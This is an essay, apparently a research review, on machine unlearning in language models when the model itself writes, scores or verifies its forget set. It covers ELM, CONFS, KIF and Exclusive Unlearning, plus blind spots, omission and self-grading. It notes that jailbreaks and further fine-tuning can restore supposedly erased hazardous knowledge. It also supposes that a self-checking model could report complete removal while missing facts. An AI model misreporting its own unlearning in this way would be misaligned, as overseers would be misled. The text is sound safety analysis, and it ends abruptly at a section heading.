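# Blind spots when a model defines the targets of its own unlearning

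## What does it mean for a model to choose what it will unlearn?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Early work aimed to delete individual records from a training dataset. Much of the current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text from web-scale collections and memorise some of it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that this text can include personal, copyrighted or outdated information. This has drawn regulators' attention, and Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, though a court later overturned the decision. The other main motive for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated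 Dataset*, give the example of a model with enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a biological weapon.

Developers have no good alternative to unlearning. Filtering web-scale data before training is hard, and retraining without the offending material costs too much. Teaching the model to refuse is cheap, but it leaves the knowledge available to anyone who finds a prompt that bypasses the refusal.

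Most unlearning methods work from two collections of examples. The forget set holds the facts or texts to remove, and the retain set holds examples on which the model should go on behaving as before. The method then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to make the sum of two penalties small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\right]$$

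Here $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to preservation. The methods differ mainly in the forget term. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to raise the model's error on the forget set. Negative preference optimisation also raises this error, but it compares the model with its original version and gives an answer less weight as it becomes improbable. Representation misdirection acts on the model's representations, the patterns of activations that encode its inputs. It pushes the representations of forget texts towards a fixed random vector and keeps those of retain texts where they were.

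All of this assumes the forget set already exists, but somebody has to make it. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) calls this step forget set curation. Suppose a rights holder asks a company to stop its model reproducing the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". The request only names a song, but the unlearning algorithm needs specific text. Lines from the song appear in a Python file, a Stack Overflow answer and a sandwich review, and Jha and colleagues found matching passages in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. The selector is the person or system that turns the request into a forget set.

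The choice of forget set can greatly affect how much unrelated ability a model loses. Zhu and colleagues applied representation misdirection to the same model with different cybersecurity forget sets, tuning the method separately for each. The model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 50.2% to 48.2% with a set curated by experts, but to 4.5% with a set that other researchers had scraped from the web and filtered by simple rules. The forgetting looked similar, as both versions scored close to chance on the hazardous questions. To build the expert set, the curators had developed a threat model, listed subfields and searched for good databases. Repeating this work for every new topic is slow, so researchers have turned to language models to select what to unlearn, sometimes using the same model they are about to edit.

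### Where the model can do the choosing

A model chooses its targets, in the sense used here, when its outputs or activations determine them. This involves no intention and can happen at four points in the process.

The most obvious way for a model to choose what it will unlearn is to write the forget text itself. *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to produce what it knows about a topic, then uses its answers as the forget set. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for people. It gives the model a name, asks for everything the model can recall about that person, and turns the answers into short questions to unlearn.

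The model can also score text from other sources. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that "language models can act as their own critics". Outsiders supply the documents, and the model's own probabilities determine how strongly each passage counts as, for example, expert writing about bioweapons. Where the model's predictions do not distinguish expert from novice writing, the method has no training signal.

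Selection can also happen less visibly, in the model's activations. *CRISP* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. It finds features that respond more to target text than to retain text and trains the model to suppress them. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) ranks features by their average activation on the forget set minus their average on the retain set, and turns down the highest scorers. People pick the texts in both cases, but the edit doesn't target whatever the features fail to separate.

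The final decision is whether the unlearning is finished. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), a language-model judge decides whether each answer discloses the algorithm to be unlearned, and its ruling serves as the reward that drives the unlearning. Most published work uses an outside model as the judge. Both *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because word-overlap scores miss paraphrased leaks. *Unlearning That Lasts* also found that the judge agreed well with human verdicts. Gandikota and colleagues rely on the model as critic but score the fluency of its output with a different model, because a self-score might be biased. Some researchers therefore already distrust self-grading, but nothing technical prevents it, and it removes the need for a second model.

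The roles can mix. In *Leak@k* (2025), every round of unlearning adds the model's own most revealing answers to the forget set, but a separate metric determines which answers are most revealing.

### Omission and false inclusion

A selector can make two kinds of error on the content a removal request covers. It can miss content that the model holds, or flag content that the model does not hold.

| | The selector flags it | The selector does not flag it |
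|---|---|---|
| **The model holds it** | Correct target | Omission |
| **The model does not hold it** | False inclusion | Correctly left alone |

A selector can also wrongly include content that the model holds and should keep, such as ordinary virology selected along with bioweapons material. The table leaves out this kind of false inclusion because the content is outside the request.

Two ratios measure how well a selector chooses what to unlearn. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of the material to be unlearned that the selector names. Precision is the share of what it names that should be unlearned. Suppose a model holds ten facts about a private individual, and she wants all ten removed. When asked what it knows about her, the model lists eight items. Six are among the ten, one is an employer the model made up, and one is a fact about a public figure with the same surname, which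 should stay. Coverage is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%.

Now the developer asks again, more insistently, and gets fourteen items, seven of them right. Coverage has risen to 70% and precision has fallen to 50%. The three facts still missing are the three about her health. Another attempt may well pick up a single omitted item, but repeating the question does little for a blind spot, which is a kind of content that the selector systematically fails to flag. Here, the cause may be that the model rarely produces medical details in response to an open question.

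Kim and colleagues deliberately created each case in the table. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors, and took fifteen question-and-answer pairs about each of twenty authors. The model learned five that the later request would include and five that it would omit. It never saw the remaining five, though a requester might still ask for their removal, which would be a false inclusion. What happened to the omitted facts depends on whether forgetting spreads. After sixty steps of gradient ascent on facts the model had learned, the probability it gave to correct answers about the other authors fell from 0.995 to 0.658. When the request also included the facts it had never seen, that probability fell to 0.412.

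Their explanation is a short piece of calculus. A small unlearning step on a forget set $F$ changes the error on any other set $D$ by roughly

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(D) \approx \eta \, \langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and each $g$ is a gradient, the direction in weight space along which error on that set rises fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, the step harms $D$ as well. For memorised facts the overlap with the retain set was small. For facts that the model had never learned there was nothing specific to undo, and the gradient overlapped broadly with everything else. Gradient ascent is a blunt method and these are synthetic authors, so I would not expect the size of the drop to carry over elsewhere. The mechanism does not depend on either.

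### Never named, or named and not erased

Suppose the model still discloses the woman's diagnosis after unlearning. Either the diagnosis was never in the forget set, or it was and the update failed to remove it. The leak looks the same from outside, but the first problem calls for a better selector and the second for a stronger unlearning method.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) show a fairly pure case of failed erasure. Standard benchmarks supplied the forget set, so no selector had missed anything. A probe is usually a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's representations, but theirs was a decoder that generates whole answers from the activations at a given layer. They trained it on 80% of the forget questions and tested it on the other 20%. One question asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a certain stag party. After negative preference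 optimisation, the model wrongly answered 2004, but the decoder, reading a layer near the end of the same model, produced the correct answer, 2005. The information was still there, but the final step from activations to words had become insensitive to it.

The unlearning method had targeted the whole forget set, including the 20% that were new to the probe. Because every item in such a test comes from the list of targets, the test can show that an erasure failed but not that something was left off the list. Finding an omission requires test items that were not used to draw up the list.

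When a developer keeps the list of targets, they can usually tell a naming failure from an erasure failure by checking whether the leaked fact is on the list. Naming the targets well does not guarantee a good result. Jha and colleagues gave the algorithm the same passages they would later test it on, and it removed nearly all of the requested lyrics and book passages, along with a lot of text that nobody had asked to remove. Blind spots, however, are naming failures, so a stronger erasure algorithm does not fix them.

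### The same model at both ends

The central worry is that a model that both picks the targets and checks the result may miss the same things twice. In the invented case, suppose erasure works perfectly on the six facts the model first named. The developer then has the model write questions about the woman and grade its own answers. It writes none about her health, for the same reason it listed no health facts earlier, whatever that reason was. The tests find nothing left, so the model reports complete removal, although the true figure is 60%.

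The share of facts that escape both picking and checking depends on how much the misses overlap. Suppose each step misses 40% of the facts. If the misses are independent, 16% of the facts (0.4 × 0.4) escape both steps. If both steps miss the same facts, 40% escape and the check adds nothing. A real model probably falls somewhere in between. The edit may also make the check less reliable, since a model that has just lost much of a subject could be worse at judging text about it.

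No published study seems to have let a model update its own unlearning targets over many rounds and then scored the outcome with an independent measure. The worry about blind spots is therefore an inference from how the parts of the process work, and there is a serious argument against it.

The argument for letting the model choose is that outsiders have blind spots too, possibly larger ones. Kim and colleagues observe that a person who asks for deletion can list her details but cannot see which of them the model memorised. Xie and colleagues object that ready-made datasets can miss what the model knows about a topic and include material that harms the model elsewhere. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) therefore has the target model write the forget data, so that the data match the limits of its own knowledge. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) compared sources of forget text and got the strongest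 forgetting from text the model had generated itself, "likely because it more directly reflects the model's own internal knowledge".

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. On a set of difficult prompts, Xie and colleagues reduced a model's average toxicity score to 0.30, compared with 0.45 for a rival method that used outside data. But their method also alternated forgetting with repair, while the rival made a single subtraction, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the source of the text. They also relied on an outside scorer to decide which of the model's outputs were relevant. More generally, these comparisons measure a model's list against an outsider's. A model could do much better than the outsider, naming six of the woman's ten facts where a stranger would have guessed three, and still leave out everything about her health.

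## How do existing methods let the model set its own targets?

In each method below, people supply documents, questions, the name of a topic or a description of what to keep, and the model determines the rest of the target. The less people supply, the more the result depends on what the model happens to recognise or generate.

### Scoring documents as expert or novice

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), a method from Gandikota and colleagues, leaves the model a fairly narrow choice. It uses the language model to classify text. A language model assigns any passage a probability that depends on the words before it. After the opening "Here is a text about biology", a textbook chapter on cells is much more probable than a finance story. By Bayes' rule, if an opening makes a passage more probable, the passage is evidence that the opening describes it correctly.

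ELM uses two openings, both written by people. One, $c_-$, introduces the text as the work of an expert in bioweapons. The other, $c_+$, introduces it as the work of a novice. The method measures how probable a passage $X$ is after each opening and after neither, and from these it builds the distribution that the edited model should have:

$$P^{\text{erased}}(X) \propto P(X)\left(\frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

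The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. In practice the calculation runs token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose the text so far is "The virus is coated in" and only three tokens can follow. With invented probabilities and $\eta = 1$, the calculation goes like this:

| Next token | No opening | Expert | Novice | Novice ÷ expert | Weight | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
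| glycoproteins | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| slime | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Each weight is the original probability times the ratio. The weights add up to 1.35, so dividing by 1.35 turns them into probabilities. "Slime" is now more probable than "glycoproteins", as it would be in a novice's text.

Training then moves a copy of the model, with weights $\theta^*$, towards these targets:

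$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}_{X \in D_{\text{erase}}}\left[\text{CE}\left(P_{\theta^*}(X),\, P^{\text{erased}}(X)\right)\right]$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. A second loss keeps the copy's predictions close to the original model's on unrelated text. Smaller models also need a third loss, for fluency, because without it they produce gibberish when asked about the erased subject. Training changes only small matrices added to the early layers, which damages other abilities less than retraining whole layers.

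Now take a token that is equally probable after both openings, like "a" in the table. Its ratio is 1, and $1^\eta = 1$ for any $\eta$, so its weight is just its original probability. The method leaves it alone, and its share drops from 0.30 to 0.22 only because of the rescaling. If the two openings give the same probability to every token $v$ at that position, even the rescaling disappears:

$$P^{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot 1^\eta}{\sum_v P(v \mid x_{<t}) \cdot 1^\eta} = P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

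The target is then the original model, and the loss is at its minimum before training starts. On that text, the erase term acts as a retain term and keeps the model's predictions as they were. A dangerous procedure written in everyday words could therefore go unerased if the model scores it as no more typical of an expert than of a novice.

Exact equality must be rare in a real model, though, and Gandikota and colleagues set $\eta$ to 500. At that strength, a token only 1% more probable after the novice opening has its weight multiplied by $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. So where the model barely distinguishes expert from novice, the target is more likely to follow small accidents of wording. Such a target might still disrupt the knowledge. When Gandikota and colleagues tried random targets on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, its score on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell to 28.7%, almost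 as low as the 27.2% from the full method. On biosecurity, random targets left the score at 57.9%, against 29.7% for the full method. The model's own judgement therefore seems to have mattered a great deal for biosecurity and very little for cybersecurity.

The questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. ELM lowered the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B from 64.4% to 29.7% and that of Meta's Llama3-8B from 71.2% to 33.3%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the four options, Zephyr went from knowing 53% of the answers to 6%, and Llama3 from 62% to 11%. We can't tell from these scores whether the answers each model still knows share a theme, as they would with a blind spot, or are scattered leftovers of an incomplete edit.

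For biosecurity, people supplied 5,000 passages of up to 700 characters each from the forget corpus that accompanies WMDP. ELM's classifier can miss something in those passages, but it cannot add a subject that the people who assembled them left out. Gandikota and colleagues warn of a false sense of security, since a model could keep harmful knowledge that their metrics do not detect.

### Answering questions that people supply

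The other methods in this group have the model write the forget text. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses unlearning for an unusual purpose, removing old knowledge so that a model can learn a new task better. Its method, Learning With Forgetting, takes questions from existing datasets on subjects such as school mathematics and dentistry. The model answers each question once, always choosing the most probable next token, and its answers become candidates for unlearning. Other answers the model might have given on a second attempt are never candidates.

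The method then ranks the candidates by what Jiang and colleagues call forgetting confidence:

$$FC(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i - \alpha\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_i} - \theta^*_i\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one of the model's weights, $\theta^*_i$ is its value after training on the new task, and $F_i$, from the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much that weight matters to the new task. The term with $\alpha$ is a single training step on the answer $x$. A high score means learning $x$ would leave weights that matter to the new task far from their values after training on it. For every seven examples of the new task, the method unlearns one of the highest-scoring answers by gradient ascent.

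This rule selects knowledge that interferes with the new task. Dental knowledge that doesn't interfere stays in the model, which is fine when the aim is better fine-tuning. If a safety tool used the same rule, it would miss every hazardous fact that didn't interfere with the new task.

The forgetting was also uneven. Accuracy on the old task fell by nearly 100% in about half of the pairings of a new task with an old one. It fell much less in others, especially those involving dentistry or psychology, which Jiang and colleagues suggest rest on richer and more structured knowledge. Some of the large drops may also exaggerate what the model lost. When it learned mathematics while unlearning multiple-choice subjects, it often wrote a sensible rationale but then failed to pick an option, apparently because it had unlearned the answer format.

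False inclusions are a problem here too. The smaller model in these experiments solved only about 20% of the mathematics problems even after training on them, so most of the mathematics answers it wrote for its own forget set were presumably wrong. Unlearning a wrong answer may not remove what the model does know.

### Searching for prompts that reveal more

Xie and colleagues try to get more out of the model by searching for better instructions. To remove toxic language, they start from the openings of sentences in two public collections, discard the original endings and have the model write its own. A search algorithm looks for the instruction that brings out the best forget data, and scores each candidate by the responses it produces:

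$$\text{Score} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{v} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^{-1}$$

The relevance $\tau$ might be a toxicity rating. The diversity $v$ is the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of different responses in a set. Four unrelated replies score 4, and four copies of one reply score 1. The overall score is a weighted harmonic mean of $\tau$ and $v$, so a poor result on either lowers it. The responses to the highest-scoring instruction join the forget set, and the next round measures diversity against everything collected so far.

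This is a sensible way to look for breadth, but the instructions it found varied little. The winning instructions from the three toxicity rounds were to generate a response that is "toxic and insulting", to provide one, and to create an AI system that can generate one. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions are not always ideal. Most of the variety in the resulting 89,497 responses probably came from the openings, which other people had collected. The Vendi score also compares only responses that exist, so if the model never produced a certain kind of abuse under these instructions, the score would not show that it was missing.

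The "release" half of the method works by subtraction. Xie and colleagues train a small add-on module on the toxic responses, which by itself would make the model more toxic, and then subtract its changes from the model's weights. Next they train a module on ordinary text and add it to repair the damage. After $t$ rounds of repair and renewed subtraction the weights are

$$\Phi^{(t)} = \Phi_0 - \mu_0\Delta\Phi^{(0)}_{\text{forget}} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\lambda_i\Delta\Phi^{(i)}_{\text{retain}} - \mu_i\Delta\Phi^{(i)}_{\text{forget}}\right)$$

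where $\Phi_0$ is the original model and $\mu_i$ and $\lambda_i$ set the size of each subtraction and addition.

On the hardest prompts, the original model's toxicity score was 0.731, calculated by taking the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt and averaging across prompts. The first subtraction lowered it to 0.342, the repair raised it to 0.469, and another subtraction lowered it to 0.305. The swings were wider when the target was the ability to recognise people's names in text. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had fallen from 0.54 to 0.03 by the third round. Training on other kinds of entity, such as places and dates, brought it back to 0.32, so much of the skill had evidently survived the subtraction.

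Xie and colleagues draw up the forget set before the first subtraction and use the same set in every round. They do not question the model again between rounds, so anything missing from the set at the start is missing from every later subtraction.

Xie and colleagues also compared self-generated with outside data by giving each source a single subtraction and tuning its strength so that the toxicity scores roughly matched, at 0.325 for outside data and 0.342 for self-generated data. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.2 to 10.4 with outside data but only to 7.8 with self-generated data. The model's own text did less damage, but there is no sign here that it covered more of the toxicity. The figures for outside data need some caution, since it scored 0.448 in the main comparison with the full method, at almost identical perplexity, and the paper doesn't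 explain the discrepancy.

The choice of relevance metric also matters. Xie and colleagues call it a mild assumption that such a metric exists, because developers need one for evaluation anyway. When they unlearned coding ability, they used whether a program passed its tests both to judge its relevance during the search and to evaluate the unlearned model. For toxicity, they say they evaluated the model with Google's Perspective API, but not which metric guided the search. If they used Perspective for both, any insult that it rates as harmless would be missing from the forget set and from the final score, and the classifier's blind spots would matter more than the model's own.

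### Writing a textbook from the name of a subject

Zhu and colleagues give the model that writes the forget set only the name of a subject, much as Kim and colleagues give only the name of a person. Following fixed prompts, the model lists ten subfields and writes twenty bullet points on each for each of four readerships, from primary-school pupils to doctoral students. It then expands every point into five chapters, and the 20,000 longest sentences become the forget set.

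In most of the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the forget sets and another model unlearned them. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues had the models write their own forget sets. The table gives biosecurity scores on WMDP after unlearning, so lower is better. Every case used representation rerouting, which trains a model's representations of the forget text away from their original directions.

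| Author of the forget set | Mistral-7B's score | Llama3-8B's score |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Human experts | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.8% | 37.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 49.4% | 53.1% |

Self-selection worked for Mistral, whose set removed slightly more than the experts' set and more than GPT-4o-mini's. Llama3's set did badly, although Llama3 had answered more of the questions correctly to begin with. The unlearning method alone can't explain the failure, since the experts' set brought Llama3 down to 29.2%. The choice of model to unlearn doesn't explain it either, because Llama3's set was also the worst of the four on Mistral. The most likely problem is that Llama3's textbook did not lead the method to the right answers, even though Llama3 could recognise them in a test.

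This result comes closer to a measured blind spot than any other in these studies, but it isn't quite one. Zhu and colleagues did not determine which topics Llama3's textbook left out, or whether it covered them all but too vaguely to be useful. Safety training may have made the model hold back on biosecurity. On Harry Potter, where it had no such reason to hold back, unlearning with the model's own set lowered its score from 75.6% to 25.2%, about as low as with GPT-4o-mini's set. This is consistent with the safety-training explanation but doesn't establish it.

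The outline helps with breadth, though not every time. When Zhu and colleagues dropped the bullet points, GPT-4o-mini's biosecurity text became more repetitive, and Llama3's score after rerouting rose from 37.7% to 65.0%. But with representation misdirection, the simplest version of the pipeline did better than the full one. Seeking breadth also brings in harmless material. One passage in the GPT-4o-mini set explains that tea is a large part of daily life in many Asian cultures, which has nothing to do with biosecurity.

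*From Domains to Instances* follows its first pass with adversarial probing, meant to uncover knowledge that the model holds only implicitly. It stops generating when the embeddings of new text (numerical summaries of its meaning) add little new information. This rule would end generation whether the model had run out of knowledge or kept avoiding the same part of the subject.

### Finding a signature in the activations

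Given a list of people to forget, a method can use the model's activations instead of its answers. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Knowledge Immunization Framework (KIF), which turns facts about real people and things from Wikipedia and the database Wikidata into prompts. Some prompts ask for a fact directly, some ask for an explanation and some contain a deliberate error. KIF records the model's activations as it processes them.

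KIF averages these activations, subtracts the average for a set of artificial negatives made from random noise, and scales the difference to length 1. The result, $d$, is the signature of that person or thing. A small component then edits each activation vector $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\langle h, d\rangle d$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the part of $h$ that points along $d$ and keeps the rest. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, then $h' = (0, 4)$.

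At this stage the model's weights are still the same. To make the change permanent, KIF runs the prompts again and applies the edit only where the signature is unusually strong. Each time it applies the edit, it logs the prompt, a refusal and the model's original answer, and trains the model to prefer the refusal. KIF can therefore miss a fact if Wikipedia doesn't contain it, as would be true of most private individuals' medical histories, or if a prompt about it doesn't evoke the signature strongly enough to trigger the edit.

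The random noise raises a different concern, because the difference between prompts about a person and noise will include whatever is common to all ordinary English, along with anything specific to the person. Mahmood and colleagues concede that the noise may not separate a subject from real off-topic prompts. This seems more likely to cause false inclusions than omissions, although the edited model lost little on most general tests. The largest drop was about 4.5 percentage points, on a set of yes-or-no questions.

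KIF scored 0.99 for forgetting on a version of the TOFU benchmark of fictitious authors, compared with 1.00 for a model retrained without those authors and 0.45 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Results on real subjects were less uniform. Mahmood and colleagues measured how often each model mentioned the subject's name and how much early probability it gave the name, even when it did not produce it. They classified four of nine models as having truly erased the subject. Three suppressed the name in their output but still favoured it internally, and in two the suppression was unstable. They describe the Llama and Mistral models as erasing consistently at every size, but in their results the 3-billion-parameter Llama is among the three that still favoured the name internally.

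Both measures depend on the person's name, so a model that described someone's illness without naming her would score perfectly. Mahmood and colleagues also ran each model only once and did not test whether jailbreaks or further training bring the knowledge back.

### Naming only what to keep

*Exclusive Unlearning* turns the request around. The developer describes what the model should keep, such as medicine or mathematics, and the method tries to remove everything else. To get text for forgetting, it has the model invent a user's message of 64 tokens and then a reply of 128 tokens, 40,000 times over. Training then minimises

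$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(x)\right] = \text{KL}\left[p_\theta \,\|\, p_u\right] - T\log V$$

where $p_u$ is the uniform distribution, $T$ is the length of the text and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The last term is fixed, so training pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability, which produces gibberish. Ordinary training on the medical or mathematical examples runs alongside. Whenever the finished model's predictions come out close to uniform, the system replaces the gibberish with a fixed refusal.

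Ordinary unlearning leaves a harmful subject in the model if nobody lists it, whereas this method removes it by default. But it also removes any useful skill that the developer forgot to list, which is a false inclusion. That is probably the better mistake, since users will complain about a missing skill, while hazardous knowledge can go unnoticed. The loss of useful skills is large, however. A small Llama model that was meant to keep only medicine fell from 13.1% to 0.5% on school mathematics, so the method suits a hospital's assistant much better than a general chatbot.

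For that model, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) fell from about 52% to between 0% and 0.3%. The rate was still 21% to 23% for a baseline that unlearned 40,000 listed harmful examples, probably because a jailbreak disguises a harmful question as something more ordinary, which moves the question's representation out of the region those examples cover.

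The method can still miss targets because it has to sample what it unlearns. The main experiments used a temperature of 2.0, which makes unusual tokens more likely. At 0.7, the model kept closer to its most common phrasing, and about 20% of the jailbreaks succeeded. It also answered 17% and 31% of the plain harmful questions in two test sets, compared with 7% and 9% for the original model. Shortening the invented user messages from 64 tokens to 16 let 33% to 40% of the jailbreaks succeed. Both results suggest that the method may not remove content that the model rarely generates.

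If a kind of message turns up once in 100,000 samples, the chance that 40,000 samples all miss it is $(1 - 10^{-5})^{40{,}000}$, or about 67%. A miss may not matter if forgetting spreads from similar text, and the low jailbreak rates suggest that it often does. There is less reason to expect forgetting to spread to content unlike anything in the sample.

Material close to the kept subject can also survive. The medical model still scored 41% on a set of four-choice science questions, down from 59% but well above chance. The inputs it had not forgotten included questions about photosynthesis and what genes consist of. The harmful test questions lay far from medicine in the model's representations. But a harmful question about medicine would fall inside the protected region, so the list of what to keep would prevent the model from forgetting it.

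Even when the method reaches content, it may hide that content rather than erase it. Further training on 400 general instructions brought the attack success rate back to about 40%.

The table sets out how the six methods divide the work.

| Method | What the model determines | What comes from outside | Where an omission could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM, Gandikota and colleagues | How strongly each token counts as expert writing | The documents and both openings | A subject is missing from the documents, or the model barely distinguishes expert from novice |
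| Learning With Forgetting, Jiang and colleagues | The answers, and which of them conflict with a new task | The questions and the new task | Nobody asks the question, or the answer does not conflict |
| Reveal and Release, Xie and colleagues | The responses that form the forget set | The openings, the search procedure and the relevance scorer | The instructions do not bring the content out, or the scorer rates it as irrelevant |
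| Self-written textbooks, Zhu and colleagues | The subfields, the bullet points and the text | The subject's name and the prompt templates | The outline skips a topic, or the text treats it too vaguely |
| KIF, Mahmood and colleagues | The activation signature, and which prompts trigger the edit | The subjects, the facts and the prompts | Wikipedia lacks the fact, or the signature is too weak |
| *Exclusive Unlearning* | The sample of text to forget | The examples of what to keep | The model rarely produces the content, or it lies close to what the developer keeps |

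## How much of what it knows does a model name when asked?

When a model names its own unlearning targets in words, coverage depends on how much of its knowledge it states. Measuring coverage requires a list of what the model knows, and no such list exists for real people. Kim and colleagues therefore used the TOFU benchmark, which consists of question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors. Their copy of Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, had learned about these authors only from those pairs. They chose 20 authors with 20 pairs each, or 400 pairs in total. The model reproduced the reference answers almost word for word when given the original questions, with an overlap score of 0.979 out of 1. Their full method recovered about 151 of the 400 pairs when the model was given only the authors' names.

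### From a name to a forget set

The CONFS method (short for Confession-to-Forget-Set) begins with a "confession", in which the model is given a name and asked for everything it remembers, including less common details. The model answers five times, with some randomness so that the lists differ. OpenAI's GPT-4o then splits the claims into single facts. In an invented example, "She was born in Lisbon, Portugal, and wrote *The Salt Road*" becomes a birth city, a birth country and a book title.

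CONFS then uses GPT-4o to find facts that could have a further detail attached, such as a book's year of publication, and prompts the original model again for that detail. The model either gives a value or replies that it doesn't know, which ends that line of questioning. GPT-4o turns each fact into a question, or into two questions if the model supplied an extra detail.

The last step is a consistency check, meant to drop answers that the model has made up. The model answers each question $q$ five more times. A small separate model estimates the probability $\Phi$ that each new answer $a_j$ contradicts the original answer $a$, and CONFS takes the average:

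$$h(q,a) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\Phi(a, a_j)$$

The pair stays in the forget set if $h$ is below 0.7, which is a fairly lenient threshold. If three of the new answers flatly contradict the original and two agree with it, $h$ is about 0.6 and the pair stays.

### How many of the 400 pairs it found

Kim and colleagues scored a forget set by having GPT-4o compare each pair with the three most similar candidates for the same author. A match needed the same attribute and value, though the wording could differ. The known pairs scored 0.983 against themselves, so the judge rarely missed an exact match.

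The counts in this table are the published ratios multiplied by the number of pairs, then rounded.

| Forget set | Pairs in the set | Known pairs found, out of 400 | Recall | Pairs in the set that match | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 71 | 0.177 | 37 | 0.094 |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 63 | 0.158 | 1,032 | 0.258 |
| CONFS, confession and splitting only | 634 | 138 | 0.345 | 113 | 0.178 |
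| CONFS, with asking again | 757 | 150 | 0.375 | 172 | 0.227 |
| CONFS, with the consistency check | 300 | 151 | 0.378 | 129 | 0.430 |

The two counts within a row can differ because one generated pair may match several known pairs, and several generated pairs may match the same known pair.

Free recall, in which a model writes questions and answers about the person, found only 71 of the known pairs, and 355 of its 392 entries matched none of them. Full CONFS found about twice as many known pairs with fewer entries, but it still missed 249.

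A large forget set can still be narrow, as the RWKU-style set shows. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning 200 famous people, has the original model write text about each person and uses that text for unlearning. Applied to the TOFU authors, this method produced 4,000 pairs, of which 1,032 matched a known pair. But those matches covered only 63 different known pairs, an average of about 16 matches each. Many of the other questions were vague, such as requests to summarize an author's writing style.

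Most of the gain in recall came at the start, when moving from free recall to confession and splitting raised the number of pairs found from 71 to 138. The two procedures also differ in their prompts and answer structure, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. Asking again added 123 entries but found only 12 new pairs. The number of matching entries rose by 59, so most of the correct additions seem to have repeated something already in the set. This is partly by design, because CONFS writes a question about the original fact as well as one about the new detail.

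The consistency check mainly improved precision. It removed 457 entries, of which about 414 matched nothing and 43 were correct. Recall barely changed, from 150 to 151 pairs found, presumably because other entries covered the same pairs as the correct ones removed. Filtering alone can't increase recall, but the judge was given only the three closest candidates, so removing a near miss may have let a real match into that set. A stricter threshold of 0.5 raised precision to 0.464 but reduced the number of pairs found to 140.

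GPT-4o supplied no facts about the authors, but it selected which details the questions covered, so the model being unlearned did not choose the targets entirely on its own. Replacing GPT-4o with a different helper made little difference. Recall was 0.374 and precision 0.390 with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and 0.350 and 0.400 with Llama-3.1-8B.

### What strict matching leaves out

A recall of 0.378 understates what the model named. One known answer gives an author's full name as Rajeev Majumdar and his birthplace as Dhaka, Bangladesh. The CONFS set had one entry placing him in Dhaka and another associating him with Bangladesh, but the judge gave no credit for either. Kim and colleagues inspected the misses and found that in more than half of them, the forget set contained at least one component of the answer. So at most 124 of the 400 pairs had no component in the set.

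Counting the others as found would be too generous, though. The CONFS question about Majumdar is about where he is located, not where he was born. An entry about another author, Behrouz Rohani, gives Tehran as his home, but the known pair gives it as his birthplace. The city is right but the relation is wrong, and removing one relation may not remove the other. Strict matching probably lowers precision too, since a correct fragment counts as a failed match.

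Kim and colleagues report totals and do not sort the missed facts by kind, so their figures cannot show whether those facts share a theme, as they would if the model had a blind spot.

### A filter cannot add anything

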